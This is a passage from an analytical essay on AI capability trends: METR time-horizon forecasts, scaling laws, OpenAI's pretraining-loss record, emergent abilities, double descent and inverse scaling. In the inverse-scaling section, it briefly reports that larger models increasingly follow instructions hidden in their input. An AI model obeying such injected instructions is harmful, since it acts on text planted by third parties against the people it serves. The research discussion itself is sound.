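One model's estimated horizon was already above that level. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite, in a table published eleven days before the date on the preprint. The model is not among the 15, though it came out in November 2025, the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it does not rule out a ceiling of 200.

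The inflection point depends heavily on one model, Opus 4.5. The best horizon rose by about 15 minutes a month from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August, then by about 10 minutes a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which looks like a curve past its inflection. If we include Opus 4.5 and let the curve pass midway between the two November models, the later gain becomes about 27 minutes a month, so growth speeds up after GPT-5 instead of slowing down.

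Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR (2026) puts its horizon at 719 minutes, more than three times the estimated ceiling, but this value comes from the newer suite of 228 tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. The change of suite raised the measured horizon by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for o3 and 11% for Opus 4.5. Even if it also raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 55%, the model's horizon on the older suite would be about 460 minutes.

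METR found other reasons to think the estimate might be too high. On private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 431 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public research problems. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Each of these corrections alone leaves Opus 4.6 at more than twice the ceiling. Combined with the correction for the suite, they would bring it down to about 180 minutes. But the same three corrections would leave Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of at least 16 hours, at about 240 minutes, still above the ceiling, so the sigmoid failed as a forecast within months.

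METR's long-run exponential also underestimated the growth in time horizons, though by less than the S-shaped curve. If we extend its seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, we get a time horizon of about 230 minutes for February 2026, a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

This partly supports Ge and colleagues, whose stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They call continued exponential improvement plausible and present a plateau as an alternative also worth considering. They also say researchers should check later which models forecast progress more accurately.

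Other passages of the paper make stronger claims. According to the abstract, the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods, and the conclusion describes growth as plateauing or possibly linear. *Position*, the version that appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, flatly denies exponential growth in its title, but its abstract repeats the modest aim and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The later measurements support the claim of fragility and count against the claim that growth had already slowed.

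### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues' other model gives a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · ( 1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*) )

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is the base capability that comes from pretraining and ordinary post-training, and *r* is the capability added by training a model to reason at length, which is zero for models without such training. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ come from the fit. In the version that fitted best, *b* and *r* are both S-curves. The base curve's inflection point is on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The reasoning curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2026.

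On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth. As those gains became too expensive, reasoning became the main source of growth. Ge and colleagues multiply the base model's ability by its reasoning ability because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful, but they acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing.

They prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which capability is the product of *k* equal S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. Between the first and the last, it is approximately

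exp( −(α/2) · (*k* − *x*/α)² )

where α is the spacing. After the last, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Growth can therefore look exponential for a long time, although no component grows exponentially for long, and the plateau arrives when the last component bends.

But the growth rate in the middle period, about *k* − *x*/α, falls each time another component bends. With four components, the doubling time is a third longer after the first bend, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third. A product of ordinary S-curves can never speed up in percentage terms, because the growth rate of each component only falls. Yet the growth rate of METR's horizons has risen since 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because the term 1 + γ₂ · *r* adds almost nothing at first and much more later. This flexibility helps it fit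 past data, but it also means that the theorem does not describe the fitted model exactly.

The Opus 4.6 result does not show whether the two-component model or METR's exponential is more accurate, because their forecasts are similar until about 3 July 2026. If both are close to the seven-month trend, both were far too low for February 2026. The early 2026 data did not test the two-component model's forecast of a plateau.

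Later data can test the model, because its formula limits how much growth remains. On 6 June 2026, the reasoning curve is at half its ceiling. From then on, the term 1 + γ₂ · *r* can at most double and the base curve should add little, so the model allows not much more than one further doubling of the horizon. On the seven-month trend, the horizon in early June would be about six hours, which puts its ceiling at roughly 12 hours. Mythos Preview had probably exceeded that before the curve was due to bend.

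On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first major update since the two forecasts diverged, with a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would complete its one remaining doubling between June and late September.

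These results are evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, but they are not yet conclusive because the tasks changed again and few models have come out since July. An S-curve also rises steeply just after its inflection point, so a few months of continued growth is weaker evidence than the total amount of growth.

The result also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes weaker performance on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such work could follow a different curve, and no comparably long record of it exists yet.

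### How long a trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that this need not happen at the time someone analyses it. He ranks their paper first in a list of premature predictions of a slowdown, ahead of forecasts of solar power and birth rates. He writes that United Nations forecasters keep predicting that falling birth rates will level off, but the rates have continued to fall.

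He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An epidemic, for example, has to slow down when it runs out of people to infect. When we do not understand the process at all, he proposes assuming by default that the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment of its life. Suppose the trend is *a* years old. It will last at least *s* more years only if the part already behind us is less than *a*/(*a* + *s*) of its whole life. If every fraction is equally likely, the probability that the trend ends within *s* years is

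1 − *a*/(*a* + *s*)

When *s* equals *a*, this is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. (Alexander also says "on average", but under this formula the mean remaining life is infinite.)

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend is the faster growth since 2024, it was two years old when he wrote, and the chance rises to 1 − 2/4, or 50%. METR found signs of another speed-up at Anthropic from October 2025. That trend was about one year old in autumn 2026, which raises the chance to 67%.

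These probabilities are compatible because they refer to different events. Growth could fall back from tenfold to threefold a year, as *METR Time Horizons* forecasts for 2026 or 2027, and the trend since 2019 would continue. However, Alexander's wording supports using the later starting dates. He says the median time until a trend changes shape should be the time since it last changed. The last change was in 2024, so by that rule his 22% is too low for the current pace.

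A change of shape can also be an acceleration, as the last clear change in METR's horizons was. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so the 50% covers every way the current pace could end, from a plateau to still faster growth.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to apply the rule to trends that have become famous, which usually happens after they have run for some time. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a similar principle proposed by the physicist J. Richard Gott and advise caution. They say it could help date an inflection point if we know when the process started. It is less suited to estimating the ceiling, because an S-curve is near its bottom or top most of the time.

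Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they do not use Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues do present a model, though it is simple and fitted to little data. Those who use Lindy's law also have to justify their choice of starting date. Whether the relevant trend began in 2019, 2024 or 2025 depends on whether the speed-ups were new processes or phases of a single one, and deciding that requires some of the knowledge the law was meant to replace.

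## Pretraining loss: scaling laws and OpenAI's published record

Researchers know a good deal about pretraining, one of the processes behind these trends. A model's loss falls as developers use more computation (compute) to train it, and the curve is regular enough to extrapolate. Developers used to keep their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a record for its base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. Their loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell steeply.

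### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss followed simple power laws. It was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict text perfectly, and no text is fully predictable. Later versions therefore add a floor:

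*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and *a* and *b* depend on the architecture, the training recipe and the text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated a loss floor of 1.69 for their text. Their results imply a *b* of about 0.15 if developers balance model size and data well. Their formula gives their own model, Chinchilla, a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

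| Compute | Gap above the floor | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10× | 0.18 | 1.87 | 15.5% |
| 100× | 0.13 | 1.82 | 16.3% |
| 1,000× | 0.09 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. A thousand times the compute raises this average by only 2.5 percentage points, but the average includes many tokens that are easy for any model. The gains can be much larger on the few tokens that depend on knowing a fact or following an argument.

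The gap falls along a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. It therefore narrows by a steady percentage each year only if compute grows by the same factor each year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, because spending grows 2.6-fold and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 22 months, and the gap narrows by 17% a year. If spending stopped growing and only the hardware improved, a tenfold increase would take almost eight years. If a developer each year added only as much compute as it started with, the gap would narrow by 10% in the first year and by 1.4% in the tenth.

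Better recipes have the same effect as extra compute. To measure this effect, Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Models reached the same performance with 12 times less compute when trained on newer data, and with 3.7 times less when they used newer designs. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. But the largest runs were tiny by commercial standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible.

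### Thirteen models on OpenAI's own code

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on this measure, until they can monitor AI systems better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, counts 13 models.

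According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of the training data. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on the code figures to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make code a poor test of their general ability.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
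|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | similar to GPT-5.5 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | similar to GPT-4 | | |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Research-level mathematics |
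| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The comparisons for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the chart on thezvi. On his reading, the base models other than GPT-4.5 made almost no progress in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

METR's fit supports him. Cotra and colleagues find a decline of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or 0.07 to 0.09 in total, depending on when in 2022 the line starts. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, which suggests little improvement after GPT-4. This is only a rough check, because a fitted line need not pass through its first and last data points.

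The flat period also included a decline. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around it, predicted the code better than GPT-4 did, but the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. If the figures are comparable, that is a regression in next-token prediction. Larger models cost more to run for every answer, so a developer may prefer a smaller one that post-training can improve. The regression therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had lost the ability to train a better base model.

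Models with equal loss may also have used different amounts of training compute. If GPT-5.2's base model is smaller than GPT-4 but matches its loss, then OpenAI improved its recipe and used the improvement to cut costs. This is why Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. The title's claim fits the models of 2026 and, to some extent, GPT-4.5, whose lower loss suggests that making models larger still worked, but it fits OpenAI's other releases between 2023 and 2025 poorly.

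OpenAI's public scores climbed steeply during those years. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 50% time horizon rose from 4 to 214 minutes and the ECI score from about 126 to 150. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This is compatible with Pachocki's statement that reasoning at length greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its log-perplexity. Epoch AI likewise linked the acceleration in three of its four measures to reasoning models.

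In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the ECI speed-up of 2024 came from OpenAI's models and is absent from Anthropic's. OpenAI's scores therefore sped up while its base models barely improved. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same shift to reasoning, arriving later. METR attributes more of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance with research.

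### The steep fall in 2026

Cotra and colleagues fit two straight lines to the record. The lines meet in February 2026, after which log-perplexity falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz says scores even better.

Some of this fall only made up for earlier regressions. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had roughly a year earlier, so the best result to date did not clearly improve until after GPT-5.5. Because the releases just before the bend were worse than GPT-4.5, a line through all releases bends more sharply than a line through only the record-setting models would.

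OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Pachocki says, though, that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be long enough for another large training run, since outsiders think one takes three to four months. gw does not claim to know that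 this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Forecasts depend on whether the new rate is lasting or a one-off recovery. If it lasts, at 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months. If the company was mostly catching up, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year, and at that rate reaching the same range would take one and a half to two years. Pachocki thinks even the faster rate could prove too low, because AI may produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

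A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability or compute, because nobody knows the floor for this text. If *b* is again 0.15, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 20 times as much compute with a floor of 0.50, and about 300 times as much with a floor of 0.65. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain matters more, so a flattening curve alone would not show that models had stopped improving.

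### What could distort the record

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 possible tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to o200k, which has about twice as many. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

Suppose the old tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model with a loss of 0.91 on the old tokens has a total error of 910 on the file. A later model that predicts the file equally well has the same total error, but dividing that total by 950 gives a loss of 0.96. The switch could therefore have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It cannot explain the drop in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again in a way that lowered the average. Dividing the total error by the number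 of characters would avoid the problem.

Changes in the training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because the models had learned from different datasets. A model that has seen more code will usually predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else, and Raschka says developers still adjust the share of code in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, part of the fall in loss reflects specialisation, but specialisation is unlikely to explain all of it, given the gains in mathematics.

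OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubts it. All the models predict the same text, so an unrepresentative sample would tend to shift their scores together and probably wouldn't cause a sudden bend. An artefact would more plausibly arise if newer training data contained more text resembling the test set, such as code in a style that OpenAI's own models helped to spread.

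No other developer has published such figures, and OpenAI's alone cannot show whether other developers had flat years too. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief thinks different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove accuracy. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

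Larsen and colleagues worry more about manipulation. A developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text would make its average loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones may exist. It can also be unclear what counts as manipulation, for example if a developer stops training models mainly to predict the next token.

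### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such abilities appear suddenly or only seem to.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

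Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring usually creates the jump. If an answer has *n* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the success rate is about *p*^*n*. For ten tokens, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 gives success rates of 0.1, 0.6, 3, 11 and 35%. The model's accuracy per token improves evenly, but a chart of its success rate stays nearly flat at first and then rises steeply.

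More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One accepts only exact answers, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. When they used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

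Their explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but the harsh scoring rule is often the one that matters in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Even if the underlying improvement is smooth, developers need to know when it will make a model useful or dangerous.

Developers can sometimes use smaller models to predict how well a larger one will do on a task. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI reports predicting GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the score depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option as well as the right one,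 so the loss on the right answer isn't enough to predict it.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that training small models directly on a task makes the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. In some cases, they could use the size of that shift to predict abilities that would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. With compute growing 3.5-fold a year, that gives just over a year's warning at most.

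Other results suggest that better scoring does not remove every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, which supports using loss as a general measure. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, even when they scored the answers on a continuous scale. That threshold is specific to their data and tokeniser, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures.

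Chance can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models at each of several sizes, varying only the random starting conditions within each size. On some tasks the models split into a group that learned the skill and a group that did not, and larger models learned it more often. A developer that trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden gain or loss even though the probability of success changed gradually.

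OpenAI's mathematical results could be an example of smooth improvement that looks sudden. The company had given its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. One bad step makes a proof fail, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 50-step proof correctly only 0.5% of the time. At 97% per step, it would succeed 22% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability could therefore look like a new ability. But the models may also differ in their post-training and in how long they can reason, so the timing alone does not show that the lower loss was responsible.

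## Experiments in which more scale or training made models worse

A model can get worse at a particular task even while its average loss falls smoothly. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that increase one input, such as model size or training time, and keep everything else the same. Comparisons of commercial releases are weaker evidence because a decline can also come from a new harness or another developer's data.

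### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that a model can be too large. A model with too few adjustable parameters misses real patterns in its training data, but one with too many also fits the random noise in that data and does worse on new data. Yet engineers routinely train neural networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described how test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model grows, a pattern they named double descent. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, keeping its first layer random and varying the number of features that layer produced. Test error fell at first, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could first fit every training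 image exactly but could not tell digits apart at all on test images. With still more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum. In a more ordinary network trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each combination of image and digit class.

Linear regression shows why the error peaks there. When a model estimates *d* coefficients from *n* noisy examples, the noise mostly averages out if *n* is much larger than *d*. If *n* equals *d*, only one set of coefficients fits all the examples, noise included, and its values can be extreme. If *d* is much larger, many sets fit perfectly, and common training methods tend to find one with small coefficients, which gives smoother predictions. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through ten points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features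 to 159 with 4,000.

When *n* is larger than *d* + 1, noise adds an average error of

σ² · *d* / (*n* − *d* − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This becomes very large as *n* approaches *d*. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, asked whether regularisation, here a penalty on large coefficients, removes the peak. For their example with 500 coefficients, standard formulas for random data give the following errors, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1:

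| Training examples | Error without penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without the penalty, nearly doubling the data from 250 to 490 examples makes the error 18 times as large. Nakkiran and Venkat's team proved that with the best penalty, more data never hurts on average in this setting, and they proved a similar result for larger models. They also found a counterexample with unusual data and noise, so the guarantee doesn't always hold.

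Modern networks show the same peak. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) varied the width of a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, and trained it to recognise small photographs, 15% of which were deliberately given wrong labels. Test error peaked at the width where the network was just large enough to fit the training set. Transformers trained to translate between languages also showed peaks, even without any false labels. For some model sizes, a transformer trained on 18,000 samples did worse than one trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset moved the peak to those sizes. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trained for longer.

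Their explanation covers all three cases. They define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Performance can suffer when that number is close to the size of the training set, whichever of the two has changed. Early stopping, which ends training when error on separate data is lowest, usually keeps a model from reaching this point. With optimal early stopping, the researchers never saw more data hurt performance, though test error still peaked in one series of ResNets as the networks grew.

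Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and the usual training methods may suppress it. The amount of data probably matters too. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters were far too few to fit all of its 1.34 trillion training tokens.

The double descent curve in one MNIST experiment may be an artefact. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) notes that the second descent begins exactly where the method of setting the networks' starting weights changes, although the paper still finds double descent in other settings. Researchers understand the peak well in simple models, but the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a complete theory is still missing.

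The second descent does not always bring test loss back down to its first minimum. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from them. The models had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters and were trained on up to 8,192 small pictures of faces. Test loss began to rise when the number of parameters was comparable to the number of images. But each image appears in training with many different patterns of noise, typically about 2,000, so the peak occurs at a far larger model size. Making a diffusion model of practical size larger can therefore increase its test loss. Beyond the peak, loss levelled off above its first minimum because the largest models came close to memorising the training images. Stopping training early removed both the peak and this plateau,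 and large models then gave the best results.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Researchers have looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. The organizers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute differed by a factor of about 100,000. Some of the models were private, so that contestants could not tailor a task to their quirks. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won the lowest prize. None won a higher prize, in many cases because the task did not show that the failure would matter in the real world.

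McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. Larger models may rely more on memorised text, imitate common mistakes in their training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow an accidental pattern in the prompt's examples. In one task, the model is told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models are more likely to write the familiar "fonder".

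Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tasks with Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Accuracy in percent on the ten tasks that use this measure was:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "not" inserted | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
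| Famous phrases with a new ending | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| Breaking a repeated pattern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing the informative fact | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 |
| A simple logical deduction | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 |
| Symbols with a new meaning | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 |
| Rounding to significant figures | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 |
| Judging bets by expected value | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 |
| Copying text that contains errors | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
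| Algebra after repetitive examples | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 |
| Average | 53 | 36 | 40 | 56 |

Wei and colleagues classify six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, one as improving throughout and four as still declining. The eleventh task, which they score by loss, tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in its input. The largest model scores higher than the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, rounding and bets, so the recovery was incomplete on the other four.

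The initial decline is also partly misleading. The correct answer in the deduction task is always "yes", so a small model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100% without any skill in logic. That task accounts for 10 of the 16 points the average falls between the two smallest models. On several other two-choice tasks, the smallest models score near 50%, as they would by guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that scores fall because medium-sized models become able to do an easier "distractor" task, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing, and so reliably choose the wrong option. They suggest that still larger models can do the real task.

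Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on the hidden-instruction task. Small models could not do even the basic copying the task requires. Loss fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then rose as larger models became able to follow the hidden instructions.

Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where PaLM's scores had still fallen as the model grew. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks but completed the altered phrases less accurately than every GPT-3 model.

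*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer open models. Larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models did worse than smaller ones on 115 problems, which make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68%, and those with at least 70 billion scored 41 to 54%. The gap is probably an overestimate, because selecting problems on which large models did worse includes some where they were just unlucky. But the pattern appears in several model families, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. According to the title, the ranking reverses when models must answer briefly, which suggests that large models lose some of these points by elaborating too much.

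### Reasoning for too long

A developer can also give a trained model more computing power by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They were looking for cases where training might lead models to use the extra reasoning badly. Because they designed the tasks to find such cases, their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does.

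In experiments with PaLM models, Wei and colleagues compared a prompt containing one solved example with the same prompt plus written reasoning. The reasoning helped the largest model on seven of ten tasks, including negated questions, where accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. But accuracy fell from 73% to about 33% on rounding and from 79% to 65% on repetitive algebra. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. A model that reasoned had to write its answer in exactly the right form, while the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the available options.

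Rechecking its answers can make a model less accurate. Suppose each check turns a right answer into a wrong one 10% of the time and a wrong answer into a right one 20% of the time. After many checks, accuracy approaches 20/(10 + 20), or 67%, regardless of where it started. Longer reasoning with more checks would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% and lower that of one that starts at 80%. Rechecking could therefore help on hard problems but hurt on easy ones.

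Longer reasoning can also stop helping. In *s1* (2025), one model scored 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. The paper found that the methods it tested eventually levelled off or could not go further, because they gave too little control over the length of reasoning or because the model filled its context window.

### Pretraining for too long

Small models are cheap to run, so developers often pretrain them for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) found that this can make the finished model worse. The paper compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard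 benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Their experiments and theory suggest that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has learned. Developers can miss this harm if they look only at pretraining loss, which steadily improves, or if they fine-tune only the final version and so have nothing to compare it with.

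OLMo-1B is a fairly extreme example. It was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for Chinchilla, so the result does not show that larger models with less data per parameter have the same problem. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the problem to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. If that is right, developers may be able to reduce the damage without training on less data.

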